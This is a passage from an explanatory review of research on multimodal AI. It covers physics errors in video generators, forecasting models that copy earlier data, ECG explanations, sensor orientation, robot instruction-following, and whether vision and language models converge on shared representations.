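MiniMax-H3 had the lowest typical error for gravity, 73.5%, while the same procedure gave an error of 3.6% on correct videos. The requested gravity had almost no effect on the gravity in the generated videos. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos.

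The error sizes should be read with caution, because videos whose motion could not be measured counted as 100% wrong. A model might also produce sensible motion even if it cannot interpret a value such as "1.62 m/s²". Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome, such as a fast book that tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one that does not. When the prompts described what should happen, the best model got both outcomes right in 42.1% of the pairs it could be judged on, but no model exceeded 12% without those descriptions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem more generally, noting that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt mentioned the fall.

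A correct outcome is also weak evidence of correct physics. Of 2,385 results for gravity, 929 had the right outcome but a large error in gravity, while only 48 had nearly the right gravity but the wrong outcome. Visual similarity is even less informative. On a standard measure of it, repeating the first frame scored better than all ten models.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of physical properties and found a similar gap. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 out of 100 for following text prompts but 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws, the best result of six models. The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the videos were correct. They also found that AI judges are unreliable on physics. A multimodal model gave the maximum score 73.7% of the time, and its scores correlated at only 0.14 with human ratings, compared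 with 0.84 for scores based on measured motion.

Neither study included Sora or Veo. *Physion-Eval* (2026) did test Sora 2. Human experts found an average of about 1.15 to 1.92 physical glitches per video, depending on the model, and Sora 2 had the fewest in first-person videos.

Video models could contain more physical knowledge than they use. Several studies have reported that physical properties are easier to read from a model's internal states than from its output. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, objects that the model computes its output from those same states, so the comparison may only show that the states hold the information in a more convenient form. In models that generate movement, he found almost no hidden knowledge about balance and flight after tuning all the probes the same way. The exception was early in generation,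 when one model's internal states contained somewhat more information than its current estimate of the result. He has much less evidence for video models.

### Have developers fixed the famous failures?

Six-fingered hands used to reveal that a picture was generated, but they are now uncommon in the output of leading generators. This claim rests on everyday observation, since neither *AMVICC* nor *TAILOR* counts fingers. Lettering has measurably improved. In *AMVICC*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rendered the lettering correctly in 43% of individual images that contained it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did so in 79%. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), GPT-Image-1.5 did better than its predecessor on text rendering and on most of the other tests.

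In *Hello, Multimodal Hallucinations*, written with Ernest Davis, Marcus predicted that developers would fix particular examples with "a band-aid of some sort or another" while countless similar ones kept failing. He was mainly discussing models that read images, which he described as lost in "a sea of correlations between words and pixels", but he saw signs of the same problem in image generation. Adding pictures of wine glasses filled to the brim to the training data would be such a fix. To test whether it worked more generally, one could ask for an unusual amount of liquid in a container the new pictures didn't show.

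Image generators seem to have improved more broadly than Marcus predicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image beat Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in all nine of *AMVICC*'s categories, which would be surprising if Google had only patched famous examples. But in *TAILOR*'s tests, the score of Google's later Nano-Banana-2 still dropped 23 points when the tool was unusual.

To try to reduce these errors, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one of the video models further on simulated scenes of 16 types of interaction, then tested it on four other types. On these, its gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and its speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. However, one version got slightly fewer pairs of outcomes right when the prompts were detailed. The four new types used familiar objects and the same ranges of gravity, friction and speed as the training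 scenes, so they resemble the new combinations that Kang's models learned to handle, not the unfamiliar speeds on which those models failed.

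## How do models fail on sensor readings and in robot control?

Sensor readings depend heavily on where the instrument sits, whereas a dog looks much the same whichever camera photographs it. A watch measures acceleration along three axes fixed to its case, so a step gives different numbers at the wrist and at the ankle. The numbers change again if the wearer turns the watch round. Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, points out that a phone rotated by 180 degrees in a trouser pocket can report every movement with the signs of two of its three axes reversed.

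Sensor data also come with very little text. The web has many captioned photographs, but people rarely write descriptions of raw accelerometer readings. Developers therefore train many sensor models on signals alone, as Google did when it hid parts of the recordings from LSM-2. To connect a signal to a language model, developers often have to generate the text artificially.

### Forecasting by copying

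A time-series foundation model learns from many kinds of measurements over time, such as traffic, weather and electricity demand, so that it can forecast a new series. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, compared six of these models with a method that needs no training and simply finds the earlier stretch of the series most like the latest readings, then copies what came next.

For a series $x_1,\dots,x_L$, the method compares the last $D$ readings with every earlier stretch of $D$ readings and notes where the closest one ends:

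$$s^*=\arg\min_{s\le L-D}\lVert x_{s-D+1:s}-x_{L-D+1:L}\rVert,\qquad \hat x_{L+h}=x_{s^*+h}.$$

Here $\hat x_{L+h}$ is the forecast $h$ steps ahead. If the copied stretch reaches the end of the series, the method repeats it.

Suppose the readings are 1, 4, 9, 5, 2, 6, 1, 4, 8 and $D=2$. The last pair is (4, 8). The closest earlier pair is (4, 9), at a distance of 1, and the next closest is (2, 6), at 2.83. The readings after (4, 9) were 5, 2, 6, 1, 4, 8, so those become the forecast, with no adjustment for the latest peak being 8 instead of 9.

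Zhang and Gilpin compared copying with six foundation models on 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until forecasts fail. Each method received 512 readings and had to forecast the next 300. Copying had a lower average error than all six models, and Chronos, the best transformer among them, needed about a million times as much computation as copying.

Results were closer on real electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Copying had the lowest average absolute error, 0.624, compared with 0.684 for Moirai and 0.873 for Chronos. But Moirai (0.851) and Time-MoE (0.893) had lower squared errors than copying (0.916). Squared error gives large misses more weight, and copying probably produces some when a heartbeat comes slightly earlier or later than the copied one.

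Chronos often copies, and its forecasts can reproduce an earlier stretch of readings almost exactly, but a model that loses to a copying method is not necessarily copying. TimesFM and Time-MoE instead produce forecasts that flatten towards the average. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this to training on squared error, which favours averaging over the possible futures. Chronos turns readings into tokens and predicts them as a language model predicts words, so it can forecast one specific continuation. It also beat the copying method when the available history was short, so it must also use other methods, such as continuing a local trend.

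Copying does well on these systems because they keep returning close to earlier states, and a longer record contains closer matches. Zhang and Gilpin showed that the error one step ahead shrinks roughly as

$$\text{error}\propto L^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the fractal dimension of the set of states the system visits. If $d=2$, four times as much history halves the error. A method with no representation of physics can therefore forecast a physical system well, and a good forecast is weak evidence that a model has learned the physics. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing what copying cannot do, such as inferring a quantity that nobody measured.

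### Simple patterns that forecasting models miss

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench, a much easier set of tests built from 28 types of artificial series. In the tests, three models (Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto) received 208 readings and forecast the next 48.

Chronos-2 continued straight lines almost perfectly, with about 1% of the error of a baseline that always guesses the historical average. On exponential growth, its error was 24% of the baseline's, and the true curve rose 1.9 times as much from step to step as the forecast. Moirai and Toto underestimated exponential growth too. They also became worse at continuing a straight line when they received a second, unrelated series.

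The most surprising failure was with leading indicators, which are series that can be used to predict another series. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the models a second series that was an exact copy of the first, running 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 values were the correct forecast. Some of the series were random walks, whose movements can't be predicted from their own past, so the second series was the only useful information. Without the indicator, Chronos-2's error was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value, and with the indicator it was 0.98 times.

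When the researchers entered the same values as known future readings, Chronos-2 used them almost perfectly. So it can copy from another series at the same point in time, but it did not detect that one series was running ahead of the other. Further training on leading indicators reduced its error relative to repeating the last value by 24%, so the architecture does not rule out learning this. Training on all 28 types at once helped very little. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect an architectural limit but acknowledge that longer training might have overcome it.

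Chronos-2 showed a similar weakness on real data from the Delaware River, where changes in the water take about 14 hours to travel between two measuring stations. Adding upstream readings reduced the error of a simple linear model with 840 parameters by 24.2%, from 8.82 to 6.69, but reduced Chronos-2's error by only 5.9%, from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 was more accurate without the upstream readings, and with them the two models were almost equally accurate.

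Small models sometimes forecast sensor readings more accurately than large pretrained ones. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) forecast the daily electricity use of one home. They fine-tuned TimesFM, which has 500 million parameters, and got an average error of 4.49. A model with under 50,000 parameters, trained only on that home, got 4.28. This is weak evidence against foundation models in general, because it concerns one household and another pretrained model, TiReX, got 3.78 without any fine-tuning, using the same lengths of history and forecast.

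### Why a language model may neglect a signal

Attaching a signal to a language model lets users ask about it in words, but it creates much the same training problem as captions do for images, because the loss is computed only on the answer's text. In *TimeSense*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that the wording of the answers contributed much more to the loss than the numbers that depended on the signal. When the model produced those numbers, it attended mainly to the text of the instruction.

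Their remedy is to make the model reconstruct the signal $X$ from its internal states as well as answer the question:

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lVert\hat X-X\rVert^2+\lVert F(\hat X)-F(X)\rVert^2.$$

$\hat X$ is the reconstruction, and $F$ is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Zhang and colleagues added the last term so that small, rapid changes would count for more. By Parseval's theorem, though, the term as written equals the second term multiplied by the number of readings, so it can only give the reconstruction as a whole more weight relative to the text. They also paired each reading with its position in the series, which helped the model locate sudden spikes.

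The resulting 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 on dividing a series into segments with different trends, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5. But the same program generated both its training data and the test. On multiple-choice questions from another source, it scored over 0.9 on trends and outliers but only around 0.7 on seasonality and volatility, which its training data didn't cover. The remedy also isn't enough by itself, since a 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.05 on finding the point where a single series changes, while the larger one scored 0.98.

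### Correct diagnoses, invented heartbeats

A model can give the right diagnosis from an ECG and still describe the trace wrongly. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's perception of the trace separately from its deduction of the diagnosis. If a model writes that the intervals between heartbeats are irregular and that the patient therefore has atrial fibrillation, measuring the intervals checks its perception, and looking up whether irregular intervals point to that disease checks its deduction.

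To check perception, they had Claude Opus 4.5 split each explanation into individual findings, write a short program for each one, and run it on the trace. A separate tool marked the waves within each heartbeat. They first tried this system on cardiologists' notes, where it confirmed 83.0% of the findings and every finding in 66.9% of the notes. When they reversed the findings, for example by changing "wide" to "narrow", it fully confirmed only 12.4% of the notes. Physicians reviewed a sample of the failed notes and traced 63% of the failures to the wave-marking tool. In 17%, the program was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong.

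Models did much worse than cardiologists. The best results came from QoQ-Med and OpenTSLM, two models trained on ECG signals. The system fully confirmed 25% to 30% of their explanations on questions about heart rhythm and the shape of the waves. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from a plot of the trace, scored about 15% on all four sets of questions. Most other results were below 10%.

Part of this gap may come from the length of the explanations. If each finding independently has an 83% chance of being confirmed, a note with two findings passes in full $0.83^2=69\%$ of the time, but an explanation with eight passes only $0.83^8=23\%$. When the researchers required the system to confirm only half the findings, 70% to 80% of the models' explanations passed, compared with 93.9% of the cardiologists' notes.

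The errors are still serious, because a reader cannot detect them from the diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed one heart attack but cited deep Q waves, a typical sign, that were not in the trace. OpenTSLM, by contrast, noticed inverted T waves but failed to connect them with a thickened heart muscle. Perception scores barely correlated with diagnostic accuracy (0.18), while deduction scores correlated strongly (0.70). The strong correlation is less informative than it looks, because an explanation scores well on deduction only if it points to the correct diagnosis.

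A correct answer here is poor evidence that the model used its input properly, as with the mirages, where models described images they had not received. Claude's explanation gives the reasons that usually accompany a heart attack diagnosis. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that it chose the diagnosis first and invented the justification afterwards. The order of the text fits this, but they did not look inside the model.

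### What happens when a watch changes wrists?

Wearable devices that recognise activities such as walking or cycling face a distribution shift whenever someone puts them on differently. Tang trained small networks on data from a sensor worn on one side of the body, then tested them on data from the other side, in people who were not in the training data. Average accuracy across five datasets was only 44.2%.

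A sensor on the other side records roughly a mirror image of the movement. Acceleration has a direction, like an arrow, and a mirror reverses it along one axis. A gyroscope measures rotation, and a mirror reverses this around the other two axes. For a change of axes $A$, the new acceleration $\tilde a$ and rotation $\tilde\omega$ are

$$\tilde a=A\,a,\qquad \tilde\omega=\det(A)\,A\,\omega.$$

The determinant $\det(A)$ is $1$ if the sensor has only been turned and $-1$ if the change is a mirror image.

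Tang's method, REFIT, tries all 48 ways of reordering and reversing the three axes. It keeps the one that best matches the training data in average acceleration, which is mostly gravity, and in the spread of the readings. It needs no labelled examples from the user and does not retrain the network. Accuracy rose to 70.5%. One of the five datasets also includes a second recording, in which people attached some of the sensors themselves. There, a version of REFIT raised accuracy from 54.7% to 95.5%. Recalculating the averages that the network uses to scale its data was enough to raise it to 80.8%.

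These networks had evidently learned a lot about the movements, since changing a few signs restored so much accuracy, but what they had learned was tied to the sensor's axes. The correction hardly helped when the sensor was on another part of the body, where accuracy rose from 25.7% to 27.4%. An ankle moves differently from a wrist, and changing the coordinates does not remove that difference.

Much larger training sets may help with this. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) assembled 18.2 million hours of motion data from more than 115,000 people, though they trained most of their models on one American health survey in which about 14,000 people wore a wrist sensor. After this training, the models were better at recognising activities from sensors on other body parts, and from other kinds of sensor, than models trained from scratch.

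This is consistent with Tang's result, because Xu, Anand and colleagues trained a new classifier with labelled examples from each new position, while Tang's networks were used in the new position without any. Pretraining on wrist data can produce features that are useful for ankles, even if a classifier trained on wrist data fails there. Someone who straps a watch to an ankle is in the same situation as Tang's users, because no one supplies labels.

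The benefit of pretraining also varied by task. The best pretrained model beat the best model trained from scratch by an average of 4.0 points of AUROC (a measure of how well a model separates two groups) for everyday activities, 16.4 for the sudden freezing some people with Parkinson's disease experience when walking, and 19.7 for predicting diseases. This comparison somewhat favours pretraining, because it uses the best of eight pretrained models but the best of only two trained from scratch. On two of the ten activity datasets, a model trained from scratch beat all eight pretrained models. Enlarging one model from 10 million to 100 million parameters made little difference, but using data from more people helped.

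### Robots that can do without instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and train it to imitate demonstrations in which people operate the robot. The operators often repeat one task many times in the same scene, so the model may be able to predict their actions from the scene alone.

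Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LangForce* by training a model without instructions. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same type of model trained with instructions. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark with four parts.

| Part of LIBERO | Without instructions (%) | With instructions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
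| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

Each scene has one task in the first three parts, but the Goal part uses the same scene for several tasks, so a robot needs an instruction to determine which one to carry out.

The explanation is the same as for captions that make a photograph unnecessary. If $a$ is the action, $\ell$ the instruction and $v$ the camera images, the information that the instruction adds about the action is limited by how uncertain the instruction is once the scene is known:

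$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

If scenes with a cabinet always come with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right-hand side is zero and the instruction cannot reduce the training loss. If the bowl is equally likely to go in the drawer or on the stove, the instruction can reduce the loss by at most 0.693 nats, the same limit as for the evenly split captions.

Lian and colleagues conclude that standard models often ignore language, but their experiments show only that a model could do so and still score well on most of these tests. The model trained with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time on the Goal tasks, so it clearly used them there. In SimplerEnv, an unfamiliar simulator, it succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, while the model without instructions almost always failed.

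### When a word overrides the picture

Robots can also link a word to a movement instead of to the object it describes. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents BeTTER, a set of tests that rearrange familiar tasks but require only movements the robot has already learned. In one test, the robot must pick up one of two objects, identified in the instruction by position or colour. During training, "red" was paired with a downward movement. The researchers then put the red object at the top. The table shows how often each model went for the correct object, where guessing would give 50%.

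| Model | "Top" (%) | "Bottom" (%) | "Red" (%) | "Blue" (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

GR00T scored 5%, far below the 50% expected from a model that had learned nothing about colours. It almost always picked the wrong object, apparently because the word "red" triggered the downward movement wherever the red object was. Being-H0.5 tended to take the top object whatever the instruction. π0.5 often stopped moving. The researchers think this happened because the word and the picture prompted opposite movements.

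A second task tested whether the models could recombine steps from their training. In training, the robot packed a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. The three models succeeded in 40% to 75% of attempts at these sequences, but in only 5%, 15% and 0% of attempts when told to pack fries and then a drink. The robot tended to reach for the burger, because every training sequence had started with one.

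The models also inferred their progress from the scene instead of tracking the steps they had completed. The training episodes started with two burgers on the table, and the robot packed one before moving on to the fries. When an episode started with a single burger, the models skipped it and went straight to the fries, as though they had already packed one.

All the percentages in these tests are multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 attempts each, so small differences between the models mean little. The training demonstrations were also ambiguous, as with the stars and moons, because nothing in them showed that "red" referred to a colour and not a direction. But these models start from networks already trained on huge amounts of text and images, which should have taught them what "red" means. Imitating the demonstrations seems to have weakened the link between the word and the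 colour.

The same three models succeed on about 97% to 99% of LIBERO's tasks. The researchers found that LIBERO can hardly reveal the problem. A version of their own model with no pretraining for robots scored 97.4% on it, slightly more than the 97.2% scored by the version pretrained on robot data and questions about images. On CALVIN, which tests robots in an unfamiliar environment, the pretrained version completed an average of 4.09 tasks in a row, out of a possible five, while the version without that pretraining completed 3.67.

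Part of the difficulty is that a robot has to react many times a second, so developers use small models and low-resolution images. The researchers tested the effect of this by asking models where things are in a picture. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters scored 27.5 out of 100, and its 2-billion-parameter version scored 6.0. Further training on robot data and questions about images raised the small model's score to 29.5, but the score fell to 7.5 when the model received a single image of 224 by 224 pixels. This may explain why the robots grabbed the wrong objects in cluttered scenes, though a question-answering test is only an indirect measure of a robot's behavior.

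### What can better training repair?

Lian and colleagues' remedy rewards a robot for actions that depend on the instruction. During training, their model predicts each action twice, once from the images alone and once from the images and the instruction. Training then tries to increase

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid\ell,v)}{p(a\mid v)},$$

where the numerator is the probability of the action given both the instruction and the scene, and the denominator is its probability given the scene alone. If the instruction raises the probability of reaching for the drawer from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio contributes $\ln 1.8=0.59$. If the instruction makes no difference, it contributes nothing. By Bayes' rule, this quantity also measures how much the action reveals about the instruction, so in practice the model estimates it by how well it can recover the instruction's words.

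The success rate in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A change in architecture accounted for 2.3 points of that gain, and the new objective for the rest. On the kitchen tasks, the rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real robot arm picked up the right vegetable in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71. With a block of a colour absent from its training data, it succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, up from 2, but still failed in most.

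This objective corrects a model that ignores the instruction, but it would probably not correct GR00T's mistake. If a robot moves down whenever it receives the word "red", the instruction is very easy to recover from its action. If the red object is always at the bottom in the demonstrations, moving down and looking for something red earn the same reward. Only demonstrations with the red object in different places can distinguish the two. Lian and colleagues also recommend more varied demonstrations, with several possible tasks in each scene, and regard this as the more fundamental solution. They developed their objective mainly because so much of the existing robot data lacks that variety and would be expensive to collect again.

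## Do models combine what they learn from different senses?

A model can process words and pictures in one network without properly connecting them, as in a robot that moves downward whenever it receives the word "red". Developers of multimodal models hope that such connections will form, so that what a model learns from text also helps it with images and sound. Researchers have looked for these connections in the networks' internal states and in the answers models give when text, video and sound conflict.

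### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks become more alike as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from text and others from images. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, the networks converge on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know objects only by their shadows. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

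Huh and colleagues measured agreement with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. A vision model turns each image in a set into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For every item $i$, one finds the $k$ items with the most similar vectors in each model, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, and computes the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all $n$ items:

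$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose there are ten captioned photographs and $k=3$. For a photograph of a red car on a beach, the vision model's nearest neighbours are a red van, a blue car and a beach umbrella. For its caption, the language model's nearest neighbours are the captions of the blue car, the umbrella and a motorbike. The models share two neighbours out of three, so this item scores 0.67. Random lists would score $k/(n-1)=3/9=0.33$ on average, so 0.67 is only twice the score expected by chance.

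In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the original test with its 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They compared the language model OpenLlama with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. The models shared about 1.35 of ten nearest neighbours (a score of 0.135), nearly 14 times as many as expected by chance. Huh and colleagues had also found that more capable language models agreed better with vision models, which was important evidence for convergence.

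### Ten neighbours among 15 million

Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours among 15 million images instead of 1,024, and the score fell to 0.008. This is still well above chance, but the two models now shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

In a small collection, the vision model and the language model may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because it is the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same make, so their choices differ even though both are sensible. Collection size cannot fully explain the mismatch, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

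The agreement between vision and language stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1% of items. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, enough to include nearly anything of the same general kind. The researchers conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Short captions leave out much of what an image shows, so the researchers also tried captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. At that length, the agreement was 51% to 58% of that between two vision models when the researchers ranked all pairs of images by distance. The figure was 77% to 85% within single categories, such as one breed of dog, and about 84% for the average positions of whole categories. The last two results are too close to give much support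 to the idea that the models disagree mainly about details, though the larger collections provide stronger evidence for it.

The tendency of more capable language models to agree more with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones agreed less with the vision model DINOv2 than the trend among older models would predict from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued for scores on tests closer to predicting the next word.

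### What still converges?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can make networks look more alike. Some similarity measures compare the overall layout of two models' representations, including the distances between items. Even unrelated networks score above zero on these measures, and this chance score rises with the number of dimensions in the representations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so larger networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

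To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images and captions no longer matched, and repeated the whole procedure many times. If $T$ is the real score and $c$ is a level that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left\{\frac{T-c}{1-c},\,0\right\}.$$

The correction turns a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 into 0.125. After correction, the global measures mostly stopped rising with model size, but the nearest-neighbour score still rose. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are close to each other.

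This is compatible with the finding that neighbours stop matching in a large collection. Gröger and colleagues describe agreement among ten neighbours out of 1,024 as local, but those ten are the nearest 1%, a level of agreement that Koepke and colleagues call coarse.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the nearest-neighbour score differs from the global measures because it is local and ignores exact distances. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, this measure also generally rose with model size, even after calibration.

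They then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well its lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$ in the two models matched, after putting both on a common scale:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln d_A-\ln d_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

With $\tau=0.1$, a link that is 10% longer in one model gets a weight of only 0.39. At this setting, local agreement fell to 39% of its original value and global agreement to 35%. Some fall was inevitable, since the weight can only lower the score. More informatively, the improvement with model size also faded as the researchers made the distance requirement stricter. Larger models agree more on which things are related, but their agreement on how closely those things are related improves much less.

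Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the models' trees had in common. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly captures local structure. They also showed that the calibration can itself create a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). It is still unclear, then, whether the global layout converges.

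Language and vision models do agree coarsely on which things are similar, but neither needs a picture of reality to do so. A language model can place cats near dogs because people use similar words about them, and a vision model can do so because they look alike. Both correlations come from the same animals. The agreement does show that text statistics contain a lot of information about the visible world, more than one might expect from the description of training text as "only form".

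### Learning about pictures from text

If text contains this information, a model trained on text should have a head start with images. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists several signs that it does. For example, earlier researchers had found that language models trained only on text can write programs that draw objects and scenes, and that a vision model trained on these drawings worked on real photographs.

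Han and colleagues tested which kinds of text help language models learn to work with images. They trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters each, every one on 30 billion tokens from a different source, such as code, law or literature. They then attached the same image encoder to every model and gave them all the same training on images. The best models scored above 42% on a group of tests that includes counting objects and judging positions in space. These models had learned from code, mathematics or academic writing, or from texts about subjects such as art and food, which often describe how things look.

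A small amount of visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Adding text that involved reasoning kept improving the results until it made up about 75% of the data. The best mixture found in a search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. Training on it gave an average score of 32.7% across 16 visual benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for a mixture with 50% reasoning text and 5% visual description.

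The benefit of reasoning text appeared with three different image encoders, two of them trained without captions. Basic perception, such as reading text in an image, depended more on the encoder and on later training with images. The benefit across encoders suggests that a model can learn a procedure from text and apply it to pictures. If so, that counts against the mechanism claim, because knowing which words tend to appear together in a computer program would hardly help a model count the chairs in a photograph.

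The gains are small, however. When Han and colleagues moved from the mixture that was best for language to a more balanced one, visual accuracy rose only from 32.4% to 33.3%, and accuracy on text fell from 53.0% to 52.7%. They used a single random seed, so these differences could partly be noise. Some of the improvement may also not involve vision. The mirage experiments showed that models can answer many benchmark questions without the image, and a model that reasons better about text should be better at answering them this way.

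### When text, video and sound disagree

A model may have useful information from several modalities and still rely on only one. Ordinary videos cannot show whether this is happening, because the picture, sound and description usually agree. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) therefore started with a video, an audio recording and a written description of the same thing, such as someone playing a guitar. The model had to recognise the subject and then answer a question about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The researchers replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about something else, and included abstaining as an answer option.

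People could identify the subject from the text, video or sound alone about 94% of the time. The ten models relied most on the text and least on the sound. The models answered about 90% of the questions correctly when all three inputs matched. Replacing the text lowered their accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points, replacing the video lowered it by 6.1, and replacing the sound made almost no difference. When only one input was still about the right subject, accuracy was 79.6% for text, 68.7% for video and 36.4% for sound.

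Trusting text may be reasonable, since a written description is often clearer than a sound. The researchers acknowledge that their descriptions may also have contained more information than the other inputs. The models' confidence is harder to justify, because when the researchers replaced two inputs, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5% but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

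When the researchers replaced all three inputs, human annotators judged abstaining to be right in about 98% of cases, but no model abstained in more than 82%. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes lowered the abstention rate further, as with Gemini 2.0, which fell from 81% to 51% on the artificially generated videos and sounds. The benchmark also penalises models for abstaining when two of the three inputs are wrong, which is more debatable, because a cautious person might decline to answer too. All ten models are from the Gemini 2.5 generation or older.

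*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu et al., 2026) tested newer models with damaged inputs instead of contradictory ones. The researchers deleted or shuffled words, added noise to the pictures and muted parts of the sound. At the heaviest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 72.6% with deleted words, 73.6% with visual noise and 80.6% with muted sound. The drop from muting would probably have been larger if the researchers had not removed many muted recordings that people could no longer interpret.

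Most surprisingly, when the pictures were very noisy, all 14 models did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Lost information cannot explain this, because deleting more words doesn't add information. Kang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on the pictures when the text is obviously broken, but still rely on text that looks nearly intact. They did not examine the networks' internal workings to test this explanation.

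### Combining facts from different modalities

Some questions require a model to combine several inputs. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models simple facts, such as "Bob is curious", as written sentences, speech or diagrams. The rules for drawing conclusions were always in text. Given the rule that curious people are purple, the model should conclude that Bob is purple.

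Adding speech and diagrams to text helped when each modality contained a different fact that was enough on its own to answer the question. Average accuracy was 98.7%, slightly above the 97% for text alone. When all three modalities repeated the same fact, accuracy was 90.7%, which was higher than with speech or diagrams alone but 5.7 points lower than with text alone.

The models did much worse when they had to combine one fact from each modality. For example, to apply the rule that anyone friendly, purple and red is clean, a model might have to find "friendly" in the diagram, "purple" in the speech and "red" in the text.

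| Model | All in diagrams (%) | All in speech (%) | All in text (%) | One fact in each (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baichuan | 50.5 | 59.4 | 87.7 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | 87.5 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 49.9 |
| MiniCPM | 74.8 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 48.8 |
| Phi-4 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 99.6 | 79.1 |
| Average | 73.2 | 82.4 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

Difficulty with individual facts cannot explain the last column. Suppose that every error came from misreading a fact, independently of the others. Accuracy with three facts in one modality would then be the cube of the model's reliability on a single fact. With one fact in each modality, the average models' accuracy would be about

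$$\sqrt[3]{0.732\times0.824\times0.946}=0.83.$$

The actual figure was 52%, so mixing the modalities caused additional errors. Phi-4 was an exception and did almost as well with mixed facts as with diagrams alone.

In a related test, one modality contained the decisive fact and the others contained distractions. Three of the models did considerably better when the researchers asked them to list all the facts first and then reason from the list. The models could already recognise the facts almost perfectly and reason well about text, but they struggled to do both at once. Listing the facts first let them do the reasoning in text. A model that fails to combine its inputs in one step may therefore still have the abilities it needs.

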